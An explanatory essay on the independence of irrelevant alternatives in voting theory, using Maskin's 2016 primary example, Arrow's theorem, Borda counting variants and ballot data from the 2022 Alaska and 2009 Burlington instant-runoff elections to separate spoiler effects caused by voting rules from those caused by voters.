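# Independence of irrelevant alternatives: do its violations come from voting rules or from voters?

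## What the independence condition asks and how an added candidate can break it

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a condition on voting rules. It comes from social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a common decision. The condition requires that the group's ranking of two candidates, A and B, depend only on how the voters rank A against B, and not on what they think of a third candidate, C. The economist Kenneth Arrow made the condition famous around 1950 as part of an impossibility theorem. Outside the theory, it mostly comes up in arguments about elections in which a candidate with no chance of winning changes who wins.

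People usually blame the voting rule in such an election. They assume, often without checking, that voters had the same preferences between A and B, and marked their ballots in the same way, with and without C on the list.

### One set of voters, four ways of counting

The economist Eric Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, works with an example modelled on the Republican presidential primaries of 2016. Three groups of voters rank three candidates:

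| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
| 35% | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |

Maskin first made this argument with the economist Amartya Sen in a New York Times essay, "How Majority Rule Might Have Stopped Donald Trump", and drew on it again in *A Modified Version of Arrow's IIA Condition*. The percentages are hypothetical. Primary voters marked only one name, so we can't tell from their ballots whether Rubio's actual supporters preferred Kasich to Trump.

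A profile is a complete list of the voters' rankings, like the one in the table. A voting rule is a procedure that turns a profile into a group ranking of the candidates, or at least into a winner. Many Republican primaries in 2016 used plurality, under which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. If everyone names their favourite, Trump gets 40 votes in every hundred, Kasich 35 and Rubio 25. But the Rubio and Kasich groups, 60 voters in every hundred, prefer Kasich to Trump. Without Rubio on the ballot, his 25 voters go to Kasich, who then beats Trump 60 to 40. Rubio is a spoiler because he loses either way, but his presence changes which of the other two wins. The switch in the order of Trump and Kasich is called a reversal.

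Pairwise majority avoids the problem here. It compares the candidates two at a time and ranks the one more voters prefer above the other. Kasich beats Trump 60 to 40 and Rubio 75 to 25, and Trump beats Rubio 75 to 25, so the group ranking is Kasich, Trump, Rubio.

Instant runoff, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, produces the same order by a different method. It eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, transfers each of those ballots to the next name on it, and repeats this until one candidate has a majority. Rubio is eliminated, his 25 ballots go to Kasich, and Kasich wins 60 to 40, just as he would have if Rubio had withdrawn.

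With three candidates, the Borda count gives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. Kasich again comes first. Per hundred voters, he gets 40 × 2 + 25 × 2 + 35 × 3 = 235 points, Trump gets 40 × 3 + 25 × 1 + 35 × 2 = 215, and Rubio gets 150.

Small changes to the profile show that rules other than plurality can also violate independence. Maskin makes one such change, giving the Rubio group 35% of the voters and the Kasich group 25%. Kasich now has the fewest first places and goes out first under instant runoff. His ballots pass to Trump, who beats Rubio 65 to 35. Without Rubio in the race, Kasich would still have beaten Trump 60 to 40.

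A different change makes the Borda count violate independence. Suppose the shares are the original ones, but the Trump voters move Rubio from third place to second, so that they rank Trump, Rubio, Kasich. Trump's total stays at 215, Kasich's drops to 195, and Rubio's rises to 190. Trump has overtaken Kasich, although no voter has changed how they rank the two. Pairwise majority produces a cycle on the same ballots, because Kasich still beats Trump 60 to 40, Trump still beats Rubio 75 to 25, and Rubio now beats Kasich 65 to 35. No group ranking can agree with all three results.

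In every column of the following table, the same 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump. Each entry shows which of the two the rule ranks higher.

| Rule | Original profile | Rubio and Kasich groups swap sizes | Trump voters put Rubio second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Trump | Trump | Trump |
| Instant runoff | Kasich | Trump | Kasich |
| Borda count | Kasich | Kasich | Trump |
| Pairwise majority | Kasich | Kasich | Kasich, but the three results form a cycle |

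Without Rubio, every entry would be Kasich. Maskin points out that with only two candidates, nearly all the common rules reduce to simple majority rule. They differ only when there is a third candidate, in how they use voters' opinions of that candidate.

### Arrow's condition and his theorem

Under Arrow's independence condition, if each voter ranks A against B the same way in two profiles, the group must too. The Borda count violates this condition between the first and last columns of the table. Forty voters moved Rubio and none changed their order of Kasich and Trump, yet the group's order of the two changed.

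No candidate entered or left the race in that comparison. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) stresses, the condition concerns two profiles over one fixed list of candidates, so applying it to an added candidate requires a further step. Maskin's convention is to treat a candidate who does not run as one whom every voter ranks last, because a candidate at the bottom of every ballot has no effect on how the others fare. If every ballot in the original profile is changed to rank Rubio last, plurality gives Kasich 60 and Trump 40. If the 25% rank Rubio first again, Trump leads Kasich 40 to 35. No voter's order of Kasich and Trump differs between the two profiles, so plurality violates the condition.

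*Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the connection by removing candidates. Its test is whether removing a candidate from the ballots before counting gives the same result as counting first and then removing the candidate from the result. A rule that always passes this test also meets Arrow's condition, because one can remove candidates until only A and B remain, and the result can then depend only on how the voters rank A against B.

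Why not simply choose a rule that meets the condition? Arrow's theorem is the answer. In 1950 Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, asked whether any method of passing from individual rankings to a group ranking could satisfy a handful of modest requirements together. In the form that is now standard there are five:

- The rule must work for any rankings the voters may hold (unrestricted domain).
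- It must always return a true ordering of the candidates, with ties allowed, and never a cycle.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the group must rank A above B (unanimity).
- There must be no dictator, meaning a voter whose every strict preference becomes the group's preference whatever the others want.
- The rule must meet the independence condition.

With three or more candidates, no rule meets all five. (Arrow's paper of 1950 had two other requirements in the place of unanimity: a candidate who rises in the voters' rankings must not fall in the group's, and no pair of candidates may have its order fixed in advance. Together with independence they imply unanimity.)

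So every rule that works from rankings violates at least one requirement. Plurality, instant runoff and the Borda count violate independence. Pairwise majority satisfies it, since Rubio has no effect on the contest between Kasich and Trump, but it does not always produce an ordering. The Marquis de Condorcet had found majority cycles by 1785, and *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) presents the theorem as an extension of his discovery. Any rule that meets the other four requirements must, on some profile, return group preferences that do not fit into one order. On this reading, cycles are the reason no acceptable ranked rule can always satisfy independence.

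The theorem establishes only that violations occur on some profile, not how often they occur. Sana and colleagues complain that a single corner case is enough for a rule to fail under the classical approach, so that approach cannot distinguish a rule that breaks independence constantly from one that hardly ever does. Miller (2018), in *Reflections on Arrow's theorem and voting rules*, concludes from the theorem that, in practice, voting rules can be neither spoilerproof nor strategyproof (a strategyproof rule never rewards a voter for misreporting a preference). Pairwise majority would be both if it were not for cycles, which Miller says seem to occur only rarely in practice. If he is right, many of the spoilers in real elections come from the choice of rule and not from mathematical necessity.

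Arrow's theorem also assumes that each voter has a settled ranking of all conceivable alternatives before knowing which will be available. This is reasonable for studying voting rules, but it excludes voters whose ranking of Kasich and Trump depends on whether Rubio is running.

### Two explanations of the same reversal

Suppose we know only that polls had Kasich beating Trump 60 to 40 in a two-way race, and that after Rubio entered, Trump finished ahead of Kasich. These facts have more than one possible explanation.

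In Maskin's example, the voting rule caused the reversal. All 60 voters who preferred Kasich to Trump still did after Rubio entered. But a plurality ballot records only a first choice, so the 25 Rubio voters' preference for Kasich over Trump was not counted. This violates Arrow's condition because the order of Kasich and Trump depended on whether voters ranked Rubio above Kasich.

But some voters may have changed their rankings. Suppose Rubio's campaign leads 12 of the 60 to reconsider Kasich, and they now prefer Trump to him. Trump then leads Kasich 52 to 48, so pairwise majority, like any rule that follows the majority between two candidates, puts Trump above Kasich. This does not violate independence, because Arrow's condition applies only if every voter ranks the two the same way in both profiles, and here 12 voters do not.

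Voters can also change their ballots without changing their preferences. Maskin notes that a one-name ballot picks the same winner as a full ranking only if people vote for their favourite. In his profile, some of Rubio's supporters might see that he is losing and vote for Kasich instead. If more than 5 of the 25 do so, Kasich passes Trump's 40 and the reversal doesn't appear, although the rule is still just as vulnerable to spoilers.

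The opposite can happen under the Borda count. Suppose the 40 Trump voters really rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio, as in the original profile, but put Rubio second on their ballots to push Kasich down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this kind of manoeuvre as a known weakness of the Borda count. The ballots are then the same as in the table's last column, and Trump beats Kasich 215 to 195. Honest ballots would have put Kasich first. The same dishonest ballots would have done the Trump voters little good under instant runoff, where Rubio still goes out first and Kasich still wins 60 to 40. The reversal therefore required both a rule that responds to Rubio's position and voters willing to exploit it.

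These explanations can look alike if we have only the vote totals. Telling them apart takes ballots that record more than one name, or evidence of what voters thought before and after the third candidate entered.

### Cause and fault

Finding what caused a reversal does not show that anything went wrong, even though saying that a rule "violated independence" makes it sound at fault. Arrow defended the condition as reasonable, but he wrote of his conditions as a group that they "are of course value judgments and could be called into question".

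Many people have questioned the independence condition. Maskin, whose example makes a good case against plurality, thinks Arrow's condition is too strict because it prevents a rule from taking any account of how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method for Final Four and Final Five elections* (2025) presents a weaker principle, under which the choice between A and B may depend on how each does against other candidates, but not on how those others do against each other. In the last column of the table, Trump beats Rubio 75 to 25 and Rubio beats Kasich 65 to 35, and the weaker principle allows both results to count in choosing between Trump and Kasich. Someone who thinks they should count may accept that the Borda count caused the reversal but deny that the reversal was a mistake.

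Voters' changes of mind need the same care. If Rubio's campaign revealed something true and important about Kasich's record, the 12 voters who left Kasich had good reason to, and a voting rule that registered the change worked as it should. If they left only because Trump looked better next to a third candidate, their judgment may be questionable, but the voting rule is hardly at fault.

The cause of a violation is largely a question of fact, which ballots, polls and experiments can help answer, while fault depends on what one wants an election to do. The factual question should come first, because people who disagree about fault can still agree on the cause, and because a remedy aimed at the wrong cause will not work. If the Republicans had used pairwise majority in Maskin's scenario, Kasich would have won, because the rule would have counted the preference of Rubio's 25 supporters for Kasich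 over Trump. The same reform would have done nothing about the 12 voters who had come to prefer Trump.

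## Which independence condition has been broken

At least three conditions go by the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Arrow's compares two profiles of voters' preferences over one list of candidates. Menu consistency compares two lists and holds voters' preferences fixed. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce's condition concerns the odds that one person picks A rather than B. A reversal is observed across two lists, so showing that it violates Arrow's condition takes a further argument, which rests partly on an assumption about the voters.

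### Three conditions with one name

In the standard form of Arrow's condition, already given, if each voter orders x and y the same way in two profiles over one list, the group must too. Arrow himself stated the condition in terms of choices from a set S of available candidates. If each voter orders the members of S the same way in two profiles, the group must choose the same winner (or the same tied winners) from S in both. The two forms are equivalent if the group makes one ranking and always picks the highest available candidate on it. If the group makes a new ranking for each list, a rule can satisfy one form and violate the other.

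Menu consistency compares the winners from different lists of candidates under the same profile. Write c(T) for the winner or winners from a list T. Contraction consistency, the part about removing candidates, requires that if x is in c(T) and is also on a shorter list S taken from T, then x is in c(S). In other words, a winner should still win after other candidates drop out. Economists call this Sen's property α or, after the statistician Herman Chernoff, the Chernoff condition. Property β, the part about adding candidates, requires that if any candidate from the short list wins on the long one, then everyone who won on the short list also wins on the long one. It matters only when there are ties, because β follows from α if every list has a single winner.

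John Nash used the same idea in his 1950 theory of bargaining. If two people would settle on x from a set of possible agreements, they should also settle on x from any smaller set that still includes it. Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, suggest that Nash was thinking of the bargainers as a single decision-maker with its own preferences. They prove that, for bargaining problems of this type, a solution meets Nash's condition exactly when it always picks the best available point according to some fixed group preference. That preference can still contain cycles. Arrow showed in 1959 that if every finite list of options may come up, consistent choices must come from a proper ranking, which cannot contain cycles.

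Luce's condition, from 1959, applies to a person whose choices vary from one occasion to the next. It requires the ratio between the probabilities of picking any two options to be the same on every list that contains both. Suppose a voter picks Kasich with probability 0.8 and Trump with probability 0.2 when only those two are running, a ratio of 4 to 1. Rubio enters, and the voter now picks him half the time. Luce's condition then requires probabilities of 0.4 for Kasich and 0.1 for Trump. If Rubio draws only on Kasich's share, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, which violates the condition even though the voter still picks Kasich more often than Trump.

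| Condition | What changes | What stays the same | What it constrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow's | Voters' opinions of other candidates | The list, and each voter's order of x and y | A voting rule |
| Menu consistency | The list | Preferences | Any person or group that chooses from lists |
| Luce's | The list | One person's tastes | The probabilities of that person's choices |

The last two are closely related. Peters and Wakker note that in their setting, where the chooser always picks exactly one option, Nash's condition, Sen's properties and Luce's version are all equivalent. They do not include Arrow's condition. Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, think that using Arrow's name for consistency axioms has helped prolong the confusion.

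### What a reversal breaks

A reversal is a change in the result between two lists of candidates, so it breaks menu consistency by itself. In Maskin's plurality example, Trump beats Kasich and Rubio when all three run, but loses to Kasich when Rubio drops out. Contraction consistency requires Trump to win both times.

Every spoiler breaks contraction consistency in this way, because the candidate who wins on the long list is also on the short list and loses there. Suppose instead that the newcomer wins, with Rubio first, Trump second and Kasich third. Trump and Kasich are now in the opposite order from the short list, so the group ranking is not menu consistent. Contraction consistency still holds, because it concerns only winners and Rubio is not on the short list. This matters little to a party choosing one nominee, but it does matter to a committee filling several seats from the ranking.

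Election totals are much weaker evidence about Luce's condition. In Maskin's example, the ratio of Kasich's votes to Trump's falls from 60:40 to 35:40 when Rubio enters. This happens because the electorate is a mixture of people with different favourites, and it doesn't show that any voter violates the condition. Rubio's supporters pick Kasich from the pair and Rubio from the three, with certainty both times, and everyone else votes as before. Testing Luce's condition requires watching the same person, or very similar people, choose repeatedly.

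Whether the reversal breaks Arrow's condition depends on how the group gets from one list to the other.

### One set of ballots and two Borda counts

Kretz and Puppe show this with seven voters and the Borda count:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | x | y | z |
| 2 | z | x | y |
| 3 | y | z | x |

With 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places, y gets 15 points, z gets 14 and x gets 13, so y wins. If we take z off the list, the result depends on which of two procedures people mean by "the Borda count".

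The officials may count again on the shorter list, with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second. Four voters prefer x to y and three prefer y to x, so x wins by 11 points to 10. Kretz and Puppe call this local counting. Alternatively, the officials may count once, over all three candidates, and keep that ranking for any list that comes up later. Since y has 15 points and x has 13, y stays ahead of x whether or not z is available. Kretz and Puppe call this global counting. (Sen, in 1977, called the two procedures the narrow and the broad Borda rule.)

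Local counting produces a reversal, because y beats x with z on the list but x beats y without it. This breaks menu consistency but not Arrow's condition in his own wording. The result on the list of x and y depends only on how voters order x and y, since the officials discard everything else before they start adding.

Global counting can't produce a reversal, because there is only one ranking, but it does break Arrow's condition. Suppose the three voters with y first change their minds about z and now rank y, x, z. Then x has 16 points, y has 15 and z has 11. No voter has changed the order of x and y, yet the group's choice between them has gone from y to x.

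| Borda count | Winner with x, y and z available | Winner with x and y available | Winner with x and y available, after three voters move z to last | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local: count again for each list | y | x | x | Menu consistency |
| Global: count once, over everyone | y | y | x | Arrow's |

This result and the usual verdict that the Borda count violates independence, which the Trump, Kasich and Rubio figures confirmed, rest on different forms of the condition. The usual verdict comes from applying the pairwise form to a single ranking of a fixed list and taking the order of x and y in that ranking as the group's opinion of them. Borda then fails, however the officials would count a shorter list. Local Borda passes when Kretz and Puppe apply Arrow's wording about choices, under which the group's opinion of x and y is whatever it would choose if they were the only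 candidates.

Elections almost always use local counting, since a candidate who withdraws early enough is left off the ballot and gets no points. Global counting is more common in committees. Suppose a hiring panel scores three applicants, learns that z has taken another job, and makes its offer to y without adding up the scores again. The panel is treating its ranking as a contingency plan, in which it moves to the next choice if the top one is unavailable. Maskin describes Arrow's idea of a group ranking in the same way.

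Replacing Borda with another rule would not avoid both failures on these ballots if the new rule follows the majority whenever only two candidates are left. Majorities prefer x to y by 4 to 3, y to z by 5 to 2, and z to x by 5 to 2. If y wins among the three, removing z makes x the winner. If x wins, removing y makes z the winner, and if z wins, removing x makes y the winner. Contraction consistency therefore fails whichever candidate the rule picks, and it also fails if the rule declares a tie.

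Arrow's theorem generalises the difficulty. A group that applies the single ordering it demands to every list is automatically menu consistent, so the theorem shows that menu consistency conflicts with Arrow's condition, given the theorem's other requirements. Kretz and Puppe consider Arrow's condition weak on its own, and the theorem restrictive because it requires the choices from every list to fit a single group preference. A spoiler therefore does not prove that a rule violates Arrow's condition, since the rule may meet that condition and violate menu consistency instead.

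### Arrow's dead candidate

Some of the confusion goes back to Arrow, who introduced his condition with a story about an election. Each voter submits a ranking of all the candidates, and then one candidate dies. Surely, he wrote, the officials should blot out the dead candidate's name on every ballot and consider only the order of the remaining names. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day. He then restated the point as a requirement about two sets of rankings. If both sets order the survivors the same way, the group must make the same choice among the survivors in both cases.

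Later readers could not see how the story led to the requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the candidate's death would naturally leave everyone's preferences as they were. The story then involves one preference profile and two lists of candidates, which looks like menu consistency. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another, and that on one reading the story is about how choices from different lists fit together. In the same year Paramesh Ray explained how Arrow's condition relates to others of the same name in economics and psychology. Blin's *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives* (1976) drew on both and concluded that Arrow's example has nothing to do with his condition unless voters' preferences depend on who is running.

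Arrow's story illustrates his condition better than its reputation suggests. Suppose officials blot out the dead candidate's name before they count, as Arrow says. Two sets of ballots that differ only in where voters put that candidate then become identical, so they must give the same result, which is Arrow's condition for the list of survivors. Now suppose, in the seven-ballot example, that z dies after polling day. If the officials blot out z and count, x beats y by 11 to 10, just as x would have done had z died before anyone voted. If they keep the original totals and merely skip z in the results, y wins by 15 to 13. The result then depends on when z died, which is what Arrow objected to, and this happens under global counting, the procedure that breaks his condition.

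The next example in Arrow's paper is harder to defend. Three members of a club rank four candidates, and first, second, third and fourth places earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Two members rank x, y, z, w, and the other ranks z, w, x, y. The totals are 10 for x, 8 for z, 7 for y and 5 for w, so x wins. Arrow then deletes y, so the first two members rank x, z, w and the other ranks z, w, x. With 3, 2 and 1 points, x and z tie at 7, and w has 4. Arrow found this plainly unreasonable, especially because all three members rank y below x.

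While y is on the list, two members rank it between x and z, so each gives x two points more than z. The third member gives z two points more than x, which leaves x ahead by two. Without y, the first two members each give x only one point more than z, and the third still gives z two points more than x, so x and z tie.

But the club has done what the dead-candidate story recommends, since it deleted y and counted what was left. This is local counting, which meets Arrow's condition. The result changed because the list changed. Kretz and Puppe are more exact. Property α holds because x remains among the winners after the deletion. The club's result violates property β because z ties for first on the short list, but when y comes back x wins and z does not.

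Arrow could have made his point with the same club by leaving y in the race. If the two like-minded members move y below z, so that they rank x, z, y, w, then x and z tie at 10 points each instead of x leading 10 to 8. The candidates are the same and no member has changed the order of x and z, but the group's ranking of x and z has changed, which breaks the pairwise form of Arrow's condition.

Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman defended Arrow against the charge of confusion in 1991, arguing that he had in mind a stronger requirement than the one he wrote down, and that his formal framework was too limited to express it. Arrow's paper gives some support to a charitable reading. Two paragraphs after the club example, he says that his first condition, which requires a group ordering for every admissible profile, is the one that links choices from different lists while preferences stay fixed.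 He adds that his independence condition assumes a fixed set of alternatives. So he could tell the two conditions apart, but he still used a failure of one to argue for the other. The example stayed in his book *Social Choice and Individual Values*, where generations of students read it.

### Treating an absent candidate as ranked last

Maskin's convention that every voter ranks an absent candidate last lets one test a spoiler against Arrow's condition without changing the list.

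The seven ballots show how a failure of menu consistency across two lists becomes a failure of the pairwise form of Arrow's condition on one list. If every voter puts z last, four rank x, y, z and three rank y, x, z. Under Borda x has 18 points, y has 17 and z has 7, so x leads y by one point, as on the list of two. Now two of the voters who prefer x to y move z to the top, and the three who prefer y to x move z to second place. This gives the original profile, in which y leads x by 15 to 13. No voter has changed the order of x and y, but their Borda ranking has reversed.

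The translation assumes two things. The first is that adding a candidate whom everybody ranks last doesn't change the voting rule's result for the others. This is true of the common rules. Under Borda, an extra name at the bottom of a ballot gives every other candidate one more point, so the gaps between them stay the same. Under plurality such a candidate gets no votes, under instant runoff they are eliminated immediately, and under pairwise majority they don't affect contests between other candidates.

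This is not true of every rule, however. Under antiplurality, each voter gives one point to every candidate except their last choice. With only Kasich and Trump on the ballot, Kasich wins by 60 points to 40, because 60 of every 100 voters prefer him. If Rubio is added at the bottom of every ballot, Kasich and Trump tie at 100 points each. A rule like this can therefore produce a reversal even when every voter ranks the newcomer last. Maskin's convention would miss it, because Kasich and Trump are already tied in the profile that is supposed to represent Rubio's absence.

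The other assumption is about the voters. Maskin builds the profile without the candidate from the profile with the candidate by moving one name on each ballot and leaving the rest in place. He therefore assumes that a voter who ranks x above y with z in the race would also do so without z. This assumption is part of how he defines an absent candidate, not a finding about voters.

If both assumptions hold, a reversal shows that the rule breaks the pairwise form of Arrow's condition, by the same steps as with the seven ballots.

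### When the voters change their minds

The argument fails without the assumption about voters. When 12 of the 60 voters who had preferred Kasich switched to Trump after Rubio entered, pairwise majority reversed its ranking of Kasich and Trump without violating Arrow's condition. Reporters would still call Rubio a spoiler, and they would be right in the sense that the group's choices are not menu consistent.

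Blin made the general point that if preferences depend on the set of candidates, adding or removing a candidate changes the profile, so the group may choose differently because its members now want something different. Blin notes that Arrow deliberately excluded such cases by assumption.

Voters need not fit that assumption. Blin repeats an example from the game theorists Luce and Howard Raiffa about a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who would order steak if the choice were steak or spaghetti. After learning that the kitchen also serves lobster, the diner takes this as a sign of a good restaurant and orders the spaghetti. These choices break menu consistency but not Arrow's condition, which constrains how people's rankings are combined and so doesn't apply to one person's choices. The diner isn't obviously unreasonable either, and Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued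 that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without looking at the chooser's aims or values. To study groups whose members choose in such ways, Kretz and Puppe have to replace Arrow's condition with one that deals with each voter's choices from each list.

Vote totals from the two lists can therefore show that menu consistency failed, but they cannot by themselves show that the voting rule caused the reversal.

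A voter's change of mind does not rule out the voting rule as a cause, either. Suppose the seven voters use a Borda count on each list, and one of the two who rank x, y, z comes to prefer y to x after z enters. In the two-way count, x beats y by 11 to 10, but once z enters, y wins with 16 points to 14 for z and 12 for x. The result would have reversed without the change of mind, because if that voter had stayed with x, y would still have won, beating x by 15 to 13.

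## Recounting the same ballots without the added candidate

In an invented example we know what every voter thought before and after z entered, but in a real election we rarely do. If voters ranked the candidates, though, we can work out what the voting rule contributed to a reversal. In the recount test, we strike the added candidate from the ballots cast and apply the same rule again. Voters' rankings of the remaining candidates don't change in a recount, so any change in the order in which those candidates finish comes from the rule.

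### Three results to compare

Arguments about spoilers usually compare two results, one with candidate C and one without. The recount adds another, which makes three:

- the full count, which uses the ballots as voters cast them, with C included;
- the recount, which uses the same ballots with C struck out;
- the fresh vote, in which people vote again and C is not on the list.

If the full count and the recount give different results, the voting rule caused the difference, because both use the same ballots. The recount and the fresh vote use the same rule and the same candidates, so any difference between their results comes from the voters. Some may have changed their minds, marked their ballots differently, or turned out for only one of the two votes.

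In *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, Brubach, Jones and colleagues (2024) define striking a candidate as removing the name from every ballot, moving everyone below it up a place, and discarding any ballot that lists nobody else.

Here are three versions of the Trump, Kasich and Rubio story, in votes per hundred:

| What the voters do | Rule | Full count | Recount without Rubio | Fresh vote without Rubio |
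|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes their mind | Plurality | Trump 40, Kasich 35 | Kasich 60, Trump 40 | Kasich 60, Trump 40 |
| 12 of Kasich's 60 move to Trump when Rubio enters | Pairwise majority | Trump 52, Kasich 48 | Trump 52, Kasich 48 | Kasich 60, Trump 40 |
| 12 of Kasich's 60 move to Trump when Rubio is not running | Plurality | Trump 40, Kasich 35 | Kasich 60, Trump 40 | Trump 52, Kasich 48 |

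The voting rule alone causes the reversal in the top row, and the voters alone cause the one in the middle row. The bottom row has no reversal because Trump leads Kasich with or without Rubio. Rubio would therefore not be seen as a spoiler, even though the rule and the voters both had an effect.

Trump leads Kasich by 5 points in the full count, trails him by 20 when the same ballots are recounted without Rubio, and leads him by 4 in a fresh vote without Rubio. With Rubio on the ballot, plurality raised Trump's margin by 25 points, while the 12 voters who prefer Kasich only when Rubio is running lowered it by 24. These effects nearly cancelled out, so Rubio's presence left Trump just 1 point better off. An unchanged result therefore doesn't show that either the rule or the voters satisfied independence.

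### A race with no minds to change

Sports scoring can show the effect of the rule alone, because there are no voters. Suppose teams A and B each enter three runners in a cross-country race, and the team with the lower sum of finishing places wins. The runners finish in the order A B B A A B. Team A's places are 1, 4 and 5, which total 10, and team B's are 2, 3 and 6, which total 11, so A wins.

Three runners from team C now join the race and finish between the third and fourth runners, without affecting anyone else's time. The finishing order is A B B C C C A A B. Team B wins with 14 points (places 2, 3 and 9), team C has 15 (places 4, 5 and 6), and team A has 16 (places 1, 7 and 8). Team A has gone from first to last although no runner on A or B has overtaken another.

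Team C's runners push everyone behind them back three places. That includes two runners from team A and one from team B, so A's total rises by 6 and B's by 3. Striking C's runners and renumbering the rest restores the 10 to 11 result. Borda scores change in a similar way when voters rank a candidate C between two others.

A rerun without team C might end differently from the recount because runners pace themselves against the people around them. The scoring system would not cause this difference.

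### Alaska and Burlington

In August 2022 Alaska used instant runoff in a special election for its seat in the US House of Representatives. Nick Begich and Sarah Palin were Republicans and Mary Peltola was a Democrat. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, compiled the ballots, leaving out write-in candidates:

| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | All first choices |
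|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,049 | | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | | 23,747 | 75,799 |

Begich had the fewest first-choice votes and was eliminated. Each of his ballots transferred to Palin or Peltola if it ranked either of them, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026.

If Palin is removed, Begich gains the 34,049 Palin ballots that ranked him second, and Peltola gains 3,652. Begich then wins by 87,859 to 79,451. No ballot changed, so the voting rule made Palin a spoiler.

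The 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, went the same way. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, give the ballots as they stood when three candidates were left:

| First choice | Kiss second | Montroll second | Wright second | No second choice | All first choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss | | 2,043 | 371 | 568 | 2,982 |
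| Montroll | 1,332 | | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |
| Wright | 495 | 1,513 | | 1,289 | 3,297 |

In Burlington's 2009 mayoral election, held under instant runoff, Montroll was eliminated before the final round, where Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. If Wright is removed from the same ballots, Montroll beats Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477. Burlington later repealed instant runoff.

Wright had the most first choices of the three, unlike the fringe candidates people usually have in mind when they talk about spoilers. In *Defining the spoiler effect*, FairVote, a group that campaigns for ranked choice voting, calls it misleading to cite him as a spoiler. For Alaska, *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (Hyman, Otis and colleagues, 2023) uses the same ballot totals and also finds that Begich wins without Palin, but argues that Palin was "far from irrelevant" to the choice between Begich and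 Peltola. If correct, this is a reason not to call the result a fault, but it does not change what the recount showed about the cause.

With three candidates, removing one loser leaves the winner facing the other, and nearly all common voting rules then elect whichever of the two the majority prefers. The original winner therefore wins both recounts only by beating each of the other two head to head. Begich would have beaten both rivals head to head in Alaska, as would Montroll in Burlington, but neither was elected.

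The shortcut also shows that, with three candidates, instant runoff passes whenever plurality does. A plurality winner who beats both rivals head to head has too many first choices to be eliminated first, and then wins the runoff. Instant runoff can also pass when plurality fails, as the Republican example showed.

We can also count the same ballots under other rules. The Borda count requires a way to score ballots that leave candidates out. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, favour splitting the points the voter did not use equally among the missing candidates. A ballot naming only Palin then gives her 3 points and the other two candidates 1.5 each.

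| Election | Plurality winner | Instant runoff winner | Borda winner | Beats both others head to head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, August 2022 | Peltola | Peltola | Begich | Begich |
| Burlington, 2009 | Wright | Kiss | Montroll | Montroll |

In Alaska, Begich gets about 400,000 Borda points, Peltola 376,000, and Palin 356,000. On these ballots, the Borda count passes the recount test in both elections, while plurality and instant runoff fail it in both.

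Neither place held a new vote without the spoiler, so we know what the rule did but not how voters would have behaved. The closest comparison is Alaska's regular election for the same seat in November 2022, but Palin ran again, along with a fourth candidate who got less than 2%. Palin again finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich. This time Peltola would have beaten every rival head to head, and Graham-Squire and McCune found no spoiler. They think higher turnout is the most likely reason for Peltola's gains. A new vote without Palin three months later would have reflected both her absence and a different electorate.

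### Why no ranked rule can always pass

The failures in Alaska and Burlington were avoidable because one candidate beat both of the others head-to-head, but sometimes no candidate does. Suppose that 25% of voters rank A, B, C, that 40% rank B, C, A, and that 35% rank C, A, B. Then 60% prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C, and 75% prefer C to A, which is a majority cycle.

As with the seven Borda ballots, any ranked rule that follows the majority between two candidates will then always have a losing candidate whose removal changes the winner. If A wins, removing B makes C the winner. If B wins, removing C makes A the winner, and if C wins, removing A makes B the winner.

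Rules differ in where they fail on these ballots. Plurality elects B with 40 first choices, and so does instant runoff, where A goes out and B beats C by 65 to 35. Both fail when we strike C. Under the Borda count C wins with 210 points to 205 for B and 185 for A, and the failure comes when we strike A. (Rules that add up grades escape this argument, because striking one name leaves the other grades as they were.)

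A rule could pass every recount without following the majority between two candidates, by giving one voter all the power or by favouring one candidate whatever the ballots contain, but few people would want such a rule. In *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion*, Delemazure, Lang and Pierczyński (2024) note that pairwise majority is the only way of choosing between each pair that meets Arrow's condition and agrees with majority rule when there are just two candidates. They also point to Kenneth May's 1952 theorem, which implies that a rule that meets Arrow's condition must follow the majority if it treats all voters alike, treats all candidates alike and responds positively to added support.

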